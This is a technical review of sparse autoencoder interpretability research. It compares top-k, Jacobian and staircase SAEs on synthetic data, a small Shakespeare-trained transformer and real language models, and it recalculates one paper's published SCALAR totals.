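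A lower reconstruction error can come with worse latents. Reducing the data from 1,536 to 256 dimensions increased the overlap between features, which made reconstruction worse for every design except matching pursuit. Matching pursuit's reconstructions improved, but its latents matched the true features less well. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that it was using chance overlaps between directions to lower the error.

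The ranking was mostly stable when Chanin and Garriga-Alonso changed the correlations, frequencies and depth of the hierarchy. But when the strength of each feature varied widely from sample to sample, the L1 SAE matched the true directions best, although F1 scores fell for every design. They could not explain the L1 result.

### Agreement with language models

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso list five results from language models that also appear in their data:

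- Matryoshka SAEs do well on tests of their latents despite poor reconstruction.
- Matching pursuit SAEs show the reverse.
- BatchTopK and JumpReLU perform about equally well.
- SAE latents are worse detectors than classifiers trained with labels.
- A higher L0 makes latents miss fewer cases but raise more false alarms.

Some of these matches are weak evidence that the data are realistic. BatchTopK and JumpReLU both apply fixed thresholds after training, so they would probably perform similarly on most data. The effect of L0 is also unsurprising, since latents that fire more often will produce more true positives and more false positives. The opposite results for Matryoshka and matching pursuit SAEs are more informative, because ranking them by reconstruction alone would have given the wrong order.

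Artificial data gives more precise results than tests on language models. Scores on SAEBench, a widely used set of language-model tests, vary noticeably from run to run, whereas the differences between seeds on SynthSAEBench were mostly too small to see on a graph. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable? (2026)* uses the artificial data to check standard SAE scores against the ground truth.

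### Is it a lower bound?

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso call SynthSAEBench a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are directions that add together, which is true of its synthetic data by construction. They argue that an SAE design that fails on this data is unlikely to work on a real language model.

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's evidence that the SAEs fail is good, though it probably overstates the gap between SAEs and simple classifiers. Classifiers trained on the same vectors had an average F1 of 0.974 on the 4,096 most common features, so the vectors contained the information needed to detect those features. But the classifiers learned from labels, and each had a threshold tuned to maximise its F1, while an SAE latent counted as firing whenever it was above zero. The SAEs also had only one latent for every four features, which rewards mixing features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso regard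 that as part of the problem to solve, since SAEs for language models are probably too small as well.

Inferring that a design will fail on a language model because it fails on artificial data also assumes that the artificial data is no harder than real activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso acknowledge that nobody can confirm this without knowing the language model's true features. A poor result is still a reason to doubt a design, especially when simple classifiers succeed on the same data.

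Success on artificial data is weaker evidence than failure, because real features may form circles or other curved shapes instead of single directions, and real activations may have structure that nobody has thought to simulate. Xiao and Wilson (2026), in *Readout Scaling Shapes Sparse Feature Recovery*, show how much one choice in generating the data can matter. They combined 16 random directions in eight dimensions, two at a time, and trained top-k SAEs on the results. They then stretched the space so that one axis was 100 times as long as another, either before or after summing the features to make the training data.

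When an SAE was trained on data in the coordinates used to generate the features, its latents had an average cosine of 0.84 with the true directions. When the full stretch was applied to those coordinates, the average was about 0.5, even though the stretch removes no information. SynthSAEBench always trains SAEs in the coordinates it uses to generate the features, so a design could do well there and still do badly on a real network if that network stretches its features unevenly.

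### Results for plain top-k

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, tested plain top-k on simpler artificial data, with 3,200 independent features in 100 dimensions and an average of 20 active at once. They gave their SAEs 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20 to match the data. They counted a feature as recovered if the direction of at least one latent was close enough to the feature's direction.

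| SAE | Features recovered, equal frequencies | Features recovered, varied frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 99.9% | 43% |
| BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | almost none | 7% to 9% |

When all features fired equally often, the three unsuccessful designs still explained about 67% of the variance, and BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200 features. When the frequencies varied, the most common feature fired about once in 16 samples and the rarest about once in 300,000. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance but recovered almost none of the less common features.

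The theory of Hindupur and colleagues does not predict this success for top-k. The number of active features varied from sample to sample, with a standard deviation of about 4.5 in the equal-frequency data, so a fixed $k$ often didn't match the true number. Yet BatchTopK, which can adapt to this variation, did far worse. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that top-k's stricter limit leaves training less room to find alternative solutions, but they don't test this explanation separately.

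Their data also show why a failure on artificial data can't always be treated as a lower bound on failure in language models. BatchTopK and JumpReLU failed almost completely on these data, although they are among the most successful designs on language models. One possible reason is the small number of dimensions. With 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions, a feature's largest overlap with another is typically between 0.35 and 0.4, more than twice the figure in SynthSAEBench.

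Matryoshka SAEs, which did best on SynthSAEBench, also failed on these simpler data. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso did not train plain top-k, so the two studies don't show whether it would do better than Matryoshka SAEs on SynthSAEBench. The results of Korznikov and colleagues suggest that plain top-k can find more of the true features than newer related designs on some data, at least when its $k$ matches the average number of active features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found in earlier work that a poor choice of L0 can make latents mix features.

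### What artificial activations cannot test

SynthSAEBench generates each vector directly from a list of features. It has no layers and doesn't compute one vector from another, so it has no true connections between latents. It can test how well top-k and related SAEs find features, but not whether Jacobian or staircase SAEs find the right connections. The same is true of Korznikov and colleagues' data.

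No published study appears to have tested either design on data with known connections. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso mention InterpBench, a collection of partly artificial transformers for research on circuits, but they think it does not apply directly to SAEs.

The closest available test may be *Sparse Transformer*, by Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026). They trained a five-layer transformer on short children's stories. Each feedforward layer has 8,192 neurons, and a top-k rule keeps only 8 of them active on each token. The layer's output is therefore a sum of 8 known directions, the kind of sum that an SAE is supposed to recover. The neurons are also fairly easy to interpret. From written descriptions, a language model could tell 87% of the time whether a neuron would fire, compared with 60% for neurons in an ordinary transformer with the same loss and 50% for guessing.

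For a top-k SAE trained on one layer's output, with the correct number of latents and the correct $k$, the cosine between each true direction and the closest latent averaged 0.465. Random directions would average about 0.24, so the SAE learned something about the true directions, but most of its latents matched them poorly. A transcoder, which works from the layer's input, averaged 0.709. Its error was 1% of the variance, compared with 3.8% for the SAE. The transcoder also did better at other values of $k$ and with BatchTopK and Matryoshka versions.

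The result suggests that information about a layer's computation can help find the units the layer uses. A Jacobian SAE pair also gets some of this information during training, through its penalty on connections, so it might do better than an ordinary SAE on the same layer. Testing this would be useful, but it would not fully test the edges between input and output latents. The sparse transformer's design fixes which directions each layer writes and which input pattern activates each neuron, but it doesn't list the features in the layer's input. Without that list, researchers can't say which edges are correct.

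## Evidence from a very small trained transformer

A trained transformer has layers, unlike artificial activations, but nobody knows which connections between its latents are correct. Fillingham and colleagues therefore judge a pair of SAEs by how few connections the model needs to keep its behaviour.

### The model and the three comparisons

Most of their results come from the four-layer Shakespeare model, which took at most five minutes to train, while each SAE took about 30. Lai and Heimersheim (2025), in *SAE regularization produces more interpretable models*, used a model of the same shape and warn that it easily overfits such a small text. Some of its connections may therefore help reproduce memorised passages.

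*Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM*, an earlier LessWrong post on a model of the same size and design, reports that many latents and connections only pass along a character's position in the text, because GPT-2-style models add position to the residual stream. Most newer language models handle position differently and should have fewer such connections. The post also reports that many latents change meaning depending on how strongly they activate. One activates strongly on the line break before a character's name and moderately on letters within the name. The post used JumpReLU SAEs, so this second finding may not apply fully to top-k SAEs.

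Fillingham and colleagues place pairs of SAEs around three parts of the model:

- **Feedforward layer:** The SAEs are on the layer's input and output, and the skip connection bypasses both. This comparison is between top-k and Jacobian SAEs.
- **Feedforward block:** The SAEs are on the residual stream before and after the layer, so the skip connection runs between them. This comparison is between top-k and staircase SAEs.
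- **Transformer block:** The SAEs are on the residual stream before the attention layer and after the feedforward layer. This comparison is also between top-k and staircase SAEs.

Jacobian and staircase SAEs never appear in the same comparison, so the scores don't show which of the two is better.

### Ranking the edges

To decide which edges between the two SAEs to cut first, Fillingham and colleagues use integrated gradients, a method that Sundararajan and colleagues introduced in 2017. If $f_j(z)$ is the value of later latent $j$ when the earlier latents have values $z$, the contribution of earlier latent $i$ is

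$$a_{ij} = z_i \int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_j}{\partial z_i}(t z)\, dt .$$

The calculation starts with every earlier latent at zero and raises them all in proportion to their real values. For each latent, it averages the slope along the way and multiplies that average by the latent's real value.

Suppose a later latent equals $\mathrm{ReLU}(z_1 + z_2 - 1)$, with $z_1 = 2$ and $z_2 = 1$, so its value is 2. The later latent stays at zero for the first third of the path, then has slope 1 with respect to each input. The average slope is therefore $\tfrac{2}{3}$, which gives contributions of $\tfrac{4}{3}$ and $\tfrac{2}{3}$. These add up to the later latent's value of 2. A Jacobian entry uses only the slope at the end of the path. Multiplying these slopes by the input latents' values would give 2 and 1, which add up to 3.

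The contributions add up exactly only if the function has no jumps. A top-k latent's value jumps when it enters the top $k$, and integrated gradients miss that jump. The ranking may therefore underrate edges that matter mainly because they switch a latent on.

Fillingham and colleagues approximate the integral with five points along the path. They repeat the calculation for 576 samples from the training data and rank each edge by the root mean square of its contributions. A second random set of samples gave almost the same scores. Squaring removes the sign, so an edge that raises a latent on some inputs and lowers it on others still ranks high. Edges that contribute on only a few samples rank low. For example, an edge that contributes 5 on one of the 576 samples and nothing on the rest scores the same as one that contributes about 0.21 every time.

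The sample is also small compared with the 262,144 possible edges between two dictionaries of 512 latents. If each sample is one token and $k$ is 10, as in the paper's reconstruction tests, 576 samples contain at most 57,600 pairs of active latents. Latents that are active only partway along the path would add some pairs, but the ranking of the weakest edges is probably still based on little data.

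### From edges to a score

The score then takes five steps:

1. Keep the $n$ highest-ranked edges. Fillingham and colleagues use 35 values of $n$, from 1 to 262,144, mostly spaced so that each is about 1.4 times the one before.
2. For each later latent, set to zero every earlier latent that has no remaining edge to it. Decode the result, run the part of the model between the SAEs, and encode again to get that one latent's value.
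3. Combine the values, using zero for any later latent that has no edges left. Decode them and run the rest of the model.
4. Measure the KL divergence from the unmodified model's predictions, averaged over all tokens in 50 prompts.
5. Plot the divergence against $n$, join the points with straight lines, and take the area under the curve.

This area is the absolute SCALAR score, and lower is better. The relative score is that area divided by the number of possible edges between the two SAEs.

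Absolute scores are in the hundreds of thousands. Dividing a score by 262,144 gives the average divergence over the range, so a score of 262,000 corresponds to an average of about 1.0. For comparison, a model that gave all 128 characters the same probability would have a divergence of at most $\ln 128$, or about 4.85.

Although the values of $n$ are closely spaced at the low end, the area counts every edge equally. Half the range lies above 131,072 edges, and the first 512 edges, already more than most people would want to read, make up only 0.2% of it. The score therefore mostly measures what happens when tens of thousands of edges remain, and circuits small enough to understand have little effect on it.

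The result also depends on what replaces the removed latents. Fillingham and colleagues set them to zero. *Proof of concept debugger for a small LLM* compares this with using values from similar inputs. In one pair of example circuits with about the same divergence, the circuit using zeros needed 59 latents and the one using replacement values needed 20. Some connections that look necessary in SCALAR may therefore carry information that could be inferred from other latents.

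A high score could also come from a poor ranking, because cutting important edges too early does extra damage. Fillingham and colleagues report no random ranking, so it is hard to tell how much of each score comes from the SAEs and how much from the order of the cuts. Other researchers do compare their circuits with random ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026), each of the 75 circuits beats all 100 of its random edge sets of the same size. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports that random circuits in language models score between 0.68 and 0.75 on a measure where 0 is perfect, while the best methods mostly score below 0.1.

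### Results by block

The table gives the absolute scores in thousands, whereas Fillingham and colleagues print some in units of 10,000 and others in units of 100,000. It numbers the blocks from 0 to 3, as the paper does.

| Part of the model | SAEs | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward layer | Top-k | 0.98 | 55.5 | 157 | 135 |
| | Jacobian | 6.86 | 41.9 | 142 | 154 |
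| Feedforward block | Top-k | 108 | 131 | 243 | 184 |
| | Staircase | 48.1 | 133 | 261 | 203 |
| Transformer block | Top-k | 374 | 262 | 337 | 188 |
| | Staircase | 348 | 431 | 699 | 424 |

Jacobian SAEs beat top-k SAEs only in blocks 1 and 2, by 24.5% and 9.6%. They scored 14% worse in block 3. They also did worse in block 0, where their score was seven times as high as top-k's, although both scores there are tiny compared with those in other blocks.

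The comparison is biased towards Jacobian SAEs, because Fillingham and colleagues used the SCALAR score to pick the best of 12 penalty weights $\lambda$ for each block. Some of the gain could come from picking the luckiest of 12 runs. But the four smallest weights all beat top-k in block 1, as did the seven smallest in block 2. Luck is unlikely to explain such a consistent pattern, though it may have inflated the gains somewhat.

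Using one weight for all four blocks would have given no benefit. Of the 12 weights, 0.0018 has the best total score across the blocks, and that total is still about 3% higher than top-k's.

The results may also vary between training runs by more than the stated errors. In block 0, raising $\lambda$ from 0.0015 to 0.0018 and then to 0.0022 changed the score from 8,740 to 6,860 and then to 10,030, with stated errors of only 540 to 710. Lai and Heimersheim trained ten models and sets of SAEs and found that their method usually improved the SAEs in one layer but sometimes made them worse. A single run per setting may not be enough to rank designs that score within a few per cent of each other.

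Fillingham and colleagues had expected Jacobian SAEs to do best in every block. They suggest that they may not have tried the best $\lambda$, or that blocks 0 and 3 are harder to make sparse this way. The first explanation is plausible for block 0, where the score jumped sevenfold between $\lambda = 0$ and the smallest non-zero weight. In block 3, every tested weight did at least 14% worse than top-k.

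### Separating edges from reconstruction

A SCALAR score can be high because the SAEs have many important edges or because they reconstruct activations badly. Even with every edge in place, a poor reconstruction changes the model's predictions. The Jacobian penalty makes reconstruction worse, so a pair of SAEs trained with it can score worse than another pair even though its connections are sparser.

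Fillingham and colleagues therefore calculated a second version for the feedforward layers, which measures divergence from the model with both SAE reconstructions in place rather than from the original model. The ranking and the cuts are the same. The scores below are again in thousands.

| | Block 0 | Block 1 | Block 2 | Block 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top-k | 8.5 | 42.2 | 102.7 | 38.6 |
| Jacobian, $\lambda$ chosen on the main score | 8.9 | 22.0 | 70.7 | 67.1 |
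| Jacobian, $\lambda$ chosen on this score | 2.0 | 8.1 | 9.5 | 56.3 |

With the original choices of $\lambda$, the Jacobian SAEs' advantage grew to 48% in block 1 and 31% in block 2. With larger penalties, their scores fell to between a tenth and a quarter of top-k's in the first three blocks, which supports the claim that the penalty makes connections sparser, at least in those blocks. In block 3, even the best setting was 46% worse than top-k, so poor reconstruction can't fully explain why the Jacobian SAEs failed there.

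The second version can't replace the first, because it gives better scores to SAEs that throw information away. If the later SAE produced the same vector for every input, cutting edges would change nothing and the score would be zero. The Jacobian SAEs with the strongest penalty in block 2 come close to this. They needed few edges to reproduce their own reconstructed model, but that model no longer behaved much like the original. Their average divergence was about 0.04 from the reconstructed model and about 1.5 from the original, compared with 0.6 from the original for top-k.

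Comparing the two versions also casts doubt on the top-k score in block 0. The top-k pair scored 977 against the original model and 8,510 against its own reconstruction, whereas in the other three blocks the score against the original model was higher. A misplaced decimal point would explain both this reversal and the sevenfold jump at the smallest $\lambda$, and would mean that Jacobian SAEs did better in three blocks instead of two. This is only a possibility, because the paper prints the low figure consistently and block 0 also gave somewhat irregular results at other penalty weights.

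### Staircase SAEs and the limit on edges

Around feedforward blocks, staircase SAEs had less than half of top-k's absolute score in block 0, but their scores were 2%, 7% and 10% higher than top-k's in the other three blocks. The improvement is limited to the first block, where the argument about features that pass through unchanged seems to apply best.

Around whole transformer blocks, the average divergence for staircase SAEs was 7% lower than for top-k SAEs in block 0, but 65%, 107% and 126% higher in blocks 1, 2 and 3. In block 2 it was 2.7, compared with 1.3 for top-k, so with the same number of edges in place, the staircase model's predictions were much further from the original model's.

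Part of the reason is that staircase pairs have more possible edges. Around a feedforward block, the earlier SAE has 512 latents and the later one 1,024, which gives twice as many possible edges as top-k. Around transformer block $b$, the two SAEs have $512(b+1)$ and $512(b+2)$ latents, so the ratio is

$$(b+1)(b+2) = 2,\ 6,\ 12 \text{ and } 20 \quad \text{for } b = 0, 1, 2, 3 .$$

Fillingham and colleagues stop every curve in the toy model at 262,144 edges. At this right-hand end of the plot, a top-k pair has all its edges, but a staircase pair in transformer block 3 has only a twentieth of its edges.

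### The published totals

Fillingham and colleagues also add the scores across all four blocks and report the percentage change for each design. These totals, which are the figures in the paper's abstract, appear to contain an error. The sums below are this report's own recalculation from the paper's table of scores.

The table gives blocks 0 and 1 in units of $10^4$, and blocks 2 and 3 in units of $10^5$. For the feedforward layer, adding the printed numbers without converting them gives

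$$\text{Top-k: } 0.0977 + 5.55 + 1.57 + 1.35 = 8.57, \qquad \text{Jacobian: } 0.686 + 4.19 + 1.42 + 1.54 = 7.84 .$$

The second sum is 8.54% lower, which is exactly the published improvement. Converting every score to thousands first gives

$$\text{Top-k: } 0.98 + 55.5 + 157 + 135 = 348, \qquad \text{Jacobian: } 6.86 + 41.9 + 142 + 154 = 345 ,$$

a reduction of only 1.1%. The other four totals follow the same pattern:

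| Comparison with top-k | Sums as printed | Published change | Converted sums, in thousands | Corrected change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jacobian, feedforward layer | 8.57 → 7.84 | −8.54% | 348 → 345 | −1.1% |
| Staircase, feedforward block, absolute | 28.17 → 22.75 | −19.24% | 666 → 645 | −3.1% |
| Staircase, transformer block, absolute | 68.85 → 89.13 | +29.46% | 1,161 → 1,902 | +64% |
| Staircase, feedforward block, relative | 28.17 → 11.36 | −59.67% | 666 → 322 | −52% |
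| Staircase, transformer block, relative | 68.85 → 25.37 | −63.15% | 1,161 → 325 | −72% |

A minus sign here means a lower score, which is better. The paper uses the opposite convention, so it reports the absolute result for transformer blocks as an improvement of −29.46%. To keep the relative scores in the same units, the table divides the staircase scores by the ratio of possible edges and leaves the top-k scores unchanged.

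All five published percentages match the unconverted sums to two decimal places, so coincidence is very unlikely. The units seem to be right, because a separate tuning table gives the top-k score in block 1 as $0.555 \times 10^5$, the same value as $5.55 \times 10^4$. Leaving out the conversion gives the first two blocks ten times as much weight as the last two, and staircase SAEs do best in the first block. The paper's totals for GPT-2 Small use a single unit, so they don't have this problem.

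A March 2026 copy of the submission record for Fillingham and colleagues' paper lists only the original version, from 10 November 2025. No correction from them has turned up elsewhere.

The corrected absolute gains for the feedforward layer and feedforward block are too small to count as evidence of an improvement. If the stated errors are independent, the Jacobian total is lower by 4,000 ± 13,000 and the staircase total by 21,000 ± 23,000. Testing both designs on the same prompts would cancel some of the uncertainty from the choice of prompts, so that part may be smaller. Variation between training runs would add to the total uncertainty.

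Staircase SAEs do worse around transformer blocks, by a difference far larger than the errors. The case for them in this model therefore depends almost entirely on the relative score.

### Whether to divide by the number of possible edges

Fillingham and colleagues argue that the absolute score is unfair to designs that allow more connections. A small dictionary can have a low absolute score even if nearly every latent in it connects to every other. A larger dictionary may also divide the same computation among more latents. Each token may then use as few edges as before, but different tokens use different edges, so any fixed number of edges covers less of the model's computation. In the extreme case where all edges matter equally, 262,144 edges would preserve everything in a top-k pair but only 5% of the staircase pair in transformer block 3. Comparing equal fractions of edges would then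 make more sense than comparing equal numbers.

Much of the improvement comes from the division itself. A staircase pair with the same absolute score as top-k would have a relative score 50% lower around a feedforward block, and up to 95% lower around a transformer block. The table compares these figures with the published reductions for each block, which the error in the totals doesn't affect.

| Part of the model | Ratio of possible edges | Change in absolute score | Reduction in relative score | Reduction from division alone |
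|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feedforward block 0 | 2 | −55% | 77.8% | 50% |
| Feedforward block 1 | 2 | +2% | 49.2% | 50% |
| Feedforward block 2 | 2 | +7% | 46.5% | 50% |
| Feedforward block 3 | 2 | +10% | 45.1% | 50% |
| Transformer block 0 | 2 | −7% | 53.5% | 50% |
| Transformer block 1 | 6 | +65% | 72.6% | 83.3% |
| Transformer block 2 | 12 | +107% | 82.8% | 91.7% |
| Transformer block 3 | 20 | +126% | 88.8% | 95% |

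In six of the eight cases, the reduction is smaller than division alone would produce. The relative score improves most in transformer block 3, where the absolute score worsens by the largest percentage.

Fillingham and colleagues warn that adding inactive latents can improve the relative score. Adding 512 dead latents to each dictionary in a top-k pair would leave the curve unchanged, because dead latents never affect anything. But it would quadruple the number of possible edges and so lower the relative score by 75%, a larger improvement than either of the paper's published totals for staircase SAEs. Staircase SAEs do use many of their additional latents, so they aren't an example of this, but the two cases can't be told apart from the relative score alone.

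The point where the curves stop also distorts the relative score. For a top-k pair, this score is the average divergence over all possible edges. For the staircase pair in transformer block 3, it is the area over the first 262,144 edges divided by all 5.2 million possible edges, which treats the divergence as zero over the remaining 95%. The divergence can't be zero there, because the SAEs' reconstruction errors remain even when no edge is missing.

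How much this matters depends on divergences that Fillingham and colleagues didn't measure. The top-k pair in that block has an average divergence of 0.72. If the staircase pair averaged more than about 0.67 over the missing part of its curve, it would lose to the top-k pair on a completed relative score too. Its average over the measured part was 1.6. The divergence should fall as more edges return, so the average over the missing part is probably lower, but the published curves don't show whether it is below 0.67.

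Other circuit benchmarks also use fractions of edges without having these difficulties. In *MIB*, Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025) apply each method to the same language model to find the edges that matter for a task. They measure performance with between 0.1% and 100% of the edges in place and take the area over that range. Every method chooses from the same set of edges, so dividing by their number can't change which method wins, whereas in SCALAR the SAE design determines how many edges there are.

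The work of tracing a circuit depends on the number of edges to examine, not their fraction of all possible edges, so a more useful comparison would be how many edges each design needs to bring the divergence below a fixed level. The curves would have to continue until both designs reached that level. The result could depend on the level chosen, since the staircase and top-k curves cross in some blocks.

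## Evidence from real language models

Researchers have tested top-k, Jacobian and staircase SAEs in real language models, but rarely on the same measure. Top-k has by far the most results. The evidence on the other two comes from a few models with at most 410 million parameters.

### Reconstruction at a given sparsity

Top-k first became popular because it reconstructed GPT-2 Small's activations better than an L1 SAE at equal sparsity. But when Gao and colleagues inserted a 16-million-latent SAE into GPT-4, the model predicted text only as well as one trained with about a tenth of its compute, even though the usual loss-recovered measure was 98.2%. That measure compares the SAE with setting activations to zero, which does so much damage that almost any reconstruction looks good beside it. Reconstruction error also doesn't reveal the very frequent latents that Anthropic's team found in June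 2024.

Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) made the broadest later comparison in *SAEBench*. They trained more than 200 SAEs of seven designs on the middle layers of Gemma-2-2B and the much smaller Pythia-160M. The dictionaries had about 4,000, 16,000 or 65,000 latents, and L0 ranged from 20 to 1,000. Besides the designs already described, they included p-annealing, which starts with an L1 penalty and gradually brings it closer to a count of active latents.

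Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly in how much of the model's loss they recovered. BatchTopK did best, followed by top-k, JumpReLU, gated, Matryoshka, p-annealing and L1 SAEs. At an L0 between 100 and 500, the first five recovered nearly the same amount. Top-k's advantage over the L1 penalty therefore also appears in a newer and larger model than GPT-2 Small, but its advantage over other recent designs is limited to very sparse SAEs.

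An SAE that reconstructs activations better at a given L0 does not necessarily describe the model better. Karvonen and colleagues give the extreme example of an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1. It could assign each activation vector its own latent and reconstruct them all perfectly, without showing what any two vectors have in common.

### How easily people and models can describe the latents

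Farnik and colleagues scored their latents with fuzzing. As in other automated scoring, a language model first writes a description of what activates the latent. A language model then uses the description to judge whether highlighted tokens in other passages activate the latent, which they do in only some of the passages. The score is the share of correct judgements.

SAEBench uses a similar test, but its judge only predicts whether a latent is active somewhere in a passage. Suppose a latent fires on the word "party" in contracts. The description "legal text" would do fairly well on this test, because the passages that activate the latent are all legal text. It would do worse on fuzzing, where the judge also has to reject other words in the same contracts.

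Jacobian SAEs and ordinary top-k SAEs had very similar fuzzing scores in every odd-numbered layer of Pythia-410M and in all layers of Pythia-70M. The penalty on connections therefore didn't make individual latents noticeably harder to describe, even though it changes which directions the SAEs learn and could have favoured ones that simplify the Jacobian but mean nothing to a reader.

However, a tie on this kind of test is weak evidence that two designs are equally good. Karvonen and colleagues note that automated scores often fail to separate SAE designs, and ordinary SAEs score about as well on networks with random weights as on trained ones. The scores also cover one latent at a time, so they don't show whether people can explain why one latent affects another.

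The evidence on staircase SAEs comes from a blind human evaluation. Fillingham and colleagues took 1,000 latents each from a top-k and a staircase SAE at layer 7 of GPT-2 Small and asked evaluators to compare them. The evaluators preferred the top-k latent 348 times and the staircase latent 342 times, and had no preference 310 times.

The published error of 15 on each count is the sampling error for 1,000 independent judgements. The two counts are linked, because a vote for one design is a vote the other doesn't get. The error on the difference is therefore

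$$\sqrt{348 + 342 - \frac{(348-342)^2}{1000}} \approx 26 .$$

The 95% interval for top-k's lead is about −45 to +57 votes. Top-k won 50.4% of the 690 comparisons with a preference, with an interval of roughly 47% to 54%. These results rule out a strong preference, such as 60 to 40, but not a small one in either direction. The interval would be wider if a few evaluators with consistent tastes made most of the judgements, or if latents varied between training runs.

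The counts also don't show what share of either design's latents people can interpret, because an evaluator with no preference may have found both latents clear or both meaningless. They support the narrower conclusion that sharing weights did not make latents much harder to interpret in this layer.

### How the Jacobian thins as the penalty grows

Farnik and colleagues trained Jacobian SAE pairs with many values of the penalty weight $\lambda$ to find out how much sparsity they could gain. They measured the share of potentially non-zero Jacobian entries that were above 0.01, and compared it with how well the model predicted text when they inserted the reconstructions.

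With very small penalties, the SAEs reconstructed activations as well as ordinary SAEs did, and the Jacobian stayed dense. As $\lambda$ rose, the share of large Jacobian entries fell steeply while the model's loss barely changed, but beyond a certain point the loss rose quickly. The chosen values of $\lambda$, about 0.5 for Pythia-410M and 1 for the smaller models, are close to that point.

The useful range of weights was similar in three models of quite different sizes. A similar range may work for training Jacobian SAEs on other models, though each of these values comes from a single layer. In the Shakespeare model, by contrast, no single weight suited every block.

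The trade-off for Pythia-410M looks somewhat better than it is because the researchers averaged the scores of the input and output SAEs, and nearly all the loss is in the output SAE. If the input SAE lost nothing and the output SAE lost four percentage points, the graph would show a loss of two. Someone tracing a circuit through several layers needs both SAEs to be accurate, so the output SAE's own score is more relevant.

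Shrinkage may explain part of this uneven damage, because only the output SAE can lower the penalty by making its latents too weak. But Farnik and colleagues found only slight shrinkage in Pythia-70M, so it probably doesn't explain all of the damage.

These measurements show that the penalty works as intended in real models. They don't show how many edges a model needs to keep its behaviour, because Farnik and colleagues counted entries below a threshold. An edge of 0.009 falls below it, but hundreds of such edges could add up to a large effect. SCALAR instead cuts edges and measures the damage.

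Even if the Jacobian is sparse on every token, the combined graph across tokens could also be large. If each token used 50 important edges and no two tokens shared any, 1,000 tokens would involve 50,000 edges. To describe how a model does a task, researchers need edges or latents that recur across examples.

### Whether the same latents recur

Li and Subramani (2026), in *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, measured how often circuits for the same task share their parts. They used six tasks, including two-digit addition, logical expressions and science questions. In another, indirect object identification, the model must complete a sentence such as "Bilbo and Frodo spoke in Rivendell before Bilbo gave Sting to". The right answer is "Frodo", the person mentioned only once.

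Their test of SAE latents used Gemma-2-2B and JumpReLU SAEs from Gemma Scope, with one SAE of about 16,000 latents after each of the model's 26 layers. They built the circuits in three steps:

1. For each of 1,000 examples, pair the input with an altered version that has a different answer. Score each latent by how much its change between the two inputs affects the probability of the correct answer, using integrated gradients.
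2. Keep the top 10% of the latents with a score. These form the circuit for that one example.
3. Put a latent in the task's circuit if it is in at least half of the examples' circuits.

They then calculated reuse, the average fraction of an example's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. They did the same for single neurons and for larger components (attention heads and whole feedforward layers).

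| Unit | Average reuse | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Attention heads and feedforward layers | 91% to 100%, depending on the task | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE latents | 17.3% | 28.3% |

The specificity gap measures how specific a circuit is to its task. It is the drop in a task's accuracy from deleting that task's own circuit, minus the average drop from deleting each of the other five tasks' circuits, as a percentage of the original accuracy. A gap near zero means that deleting another task's circuit does about as much damage, on average, as deleting the task's own.

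SAE latents separated tasks much better than large components did, but no better than neurons. They were only slightly more consistent than neurons, and most of that advantage came from addition, where reuse was 41% for latents and 4% for neurons. Without addition, the averages are about 13% for latents and 10% for neurons. When a latent had to appear in three-quarters of the examples instead of half, reuse was at most 8.4% on every task.

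A circuit built from common latents can miss latents that matter for individual examples, as the name task shows. The model still answered every example correctly after Li and Subramani deleted the 256 latents in the task's circuit. When they instead deleted each example's own top latents, the log probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20. A fall of 12 divides the probability by about 160,000. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared latents represent the sentence template, while the latents that pick out the name differ from one example to the next.

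This finding is a reason for caution about SCALAR's ranking, which places an edge near the bottom if it matters on only a few samples. If the name task is typical, those edges may be the ones that determine the answer. The ranking also depends on how importance is assigned. In the main study of five models, Li and Subramani used two methods for assigning importance, and the circuits from the two methods for the same task shared only 23% of their combined set of components, or 16% for neurons.

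The low reuse could have come from feature splitting, where different examples use different narrow latents for the same concept. A test of this explanation repeated three tasks with SAEs four times as wide. Reuse stayed about the same on two tasks and fell slightly on addition, so dictionary size seems to have little effect on reuse in this range.

Deleting the latent circuits did about as much damage as deleting the neuron circuits, with about a tenth as many units (226 on average, compared with 2,242). Part of this apparent advantage comes from the selection rule. It started with the top 10% of all 239,616 neurons, or about 24,000 per example, but only the top 10% of the latents whose activity differed between the two inputs, or about 1,100 to 3,100. The neuron circuits were therefore roughly 8 to 22 times as large at the start. Li and Subramani also cite work by Arora and colleagues that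 suggests neuron circuits can be as sparse as latent circuits. Deleting equal numbers of neurons and latents would show how much the SAE adds.

The SAEs also left much of the variance in the model's activity unexplained, from 6% at the first layer to 53% near the end. The researchers kept this unexplained part in place during every deletion, so the deletions did not remove any computation it carried. They studied sets of latents in JumpReLU SAEs, not edges between top-k latents. A Jacobian penalty or shared weights might make circuits more consistent, but neither is designed to do so directly, since both losses treat each token separately.

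### Practical tests in SAEBench

SAEBench has eight measures, and several of them test whether a researcher can use latents to change or analyse a model:

- **Unlearning:** The researchers force latents linked to biology to negative values whenever they fire. The model should then fail questions about dangerous biology but still answer questions on other subjects.
- **RAVEL:** They try to change one fact about a subject and leave the others alone, such as making the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that its people speak French.
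- **Spurious correlation removal:** They train a classifier of people's professions on data where profession is linked to gender. They then delete a few latents related to gender and check whether the classifier gets better at recognising professions.
- **Targeted probe perturbation:** They delete the latents for one class of text and check that only the classifier for that class gets worse.

The remaining measures are loss recovered, automated interpretability, absorption and sparse probing. Sparse probing picks the latent that best distinguishes texts with a given property, such as positive sentiment, and tests how well a classifier works using only that latent.

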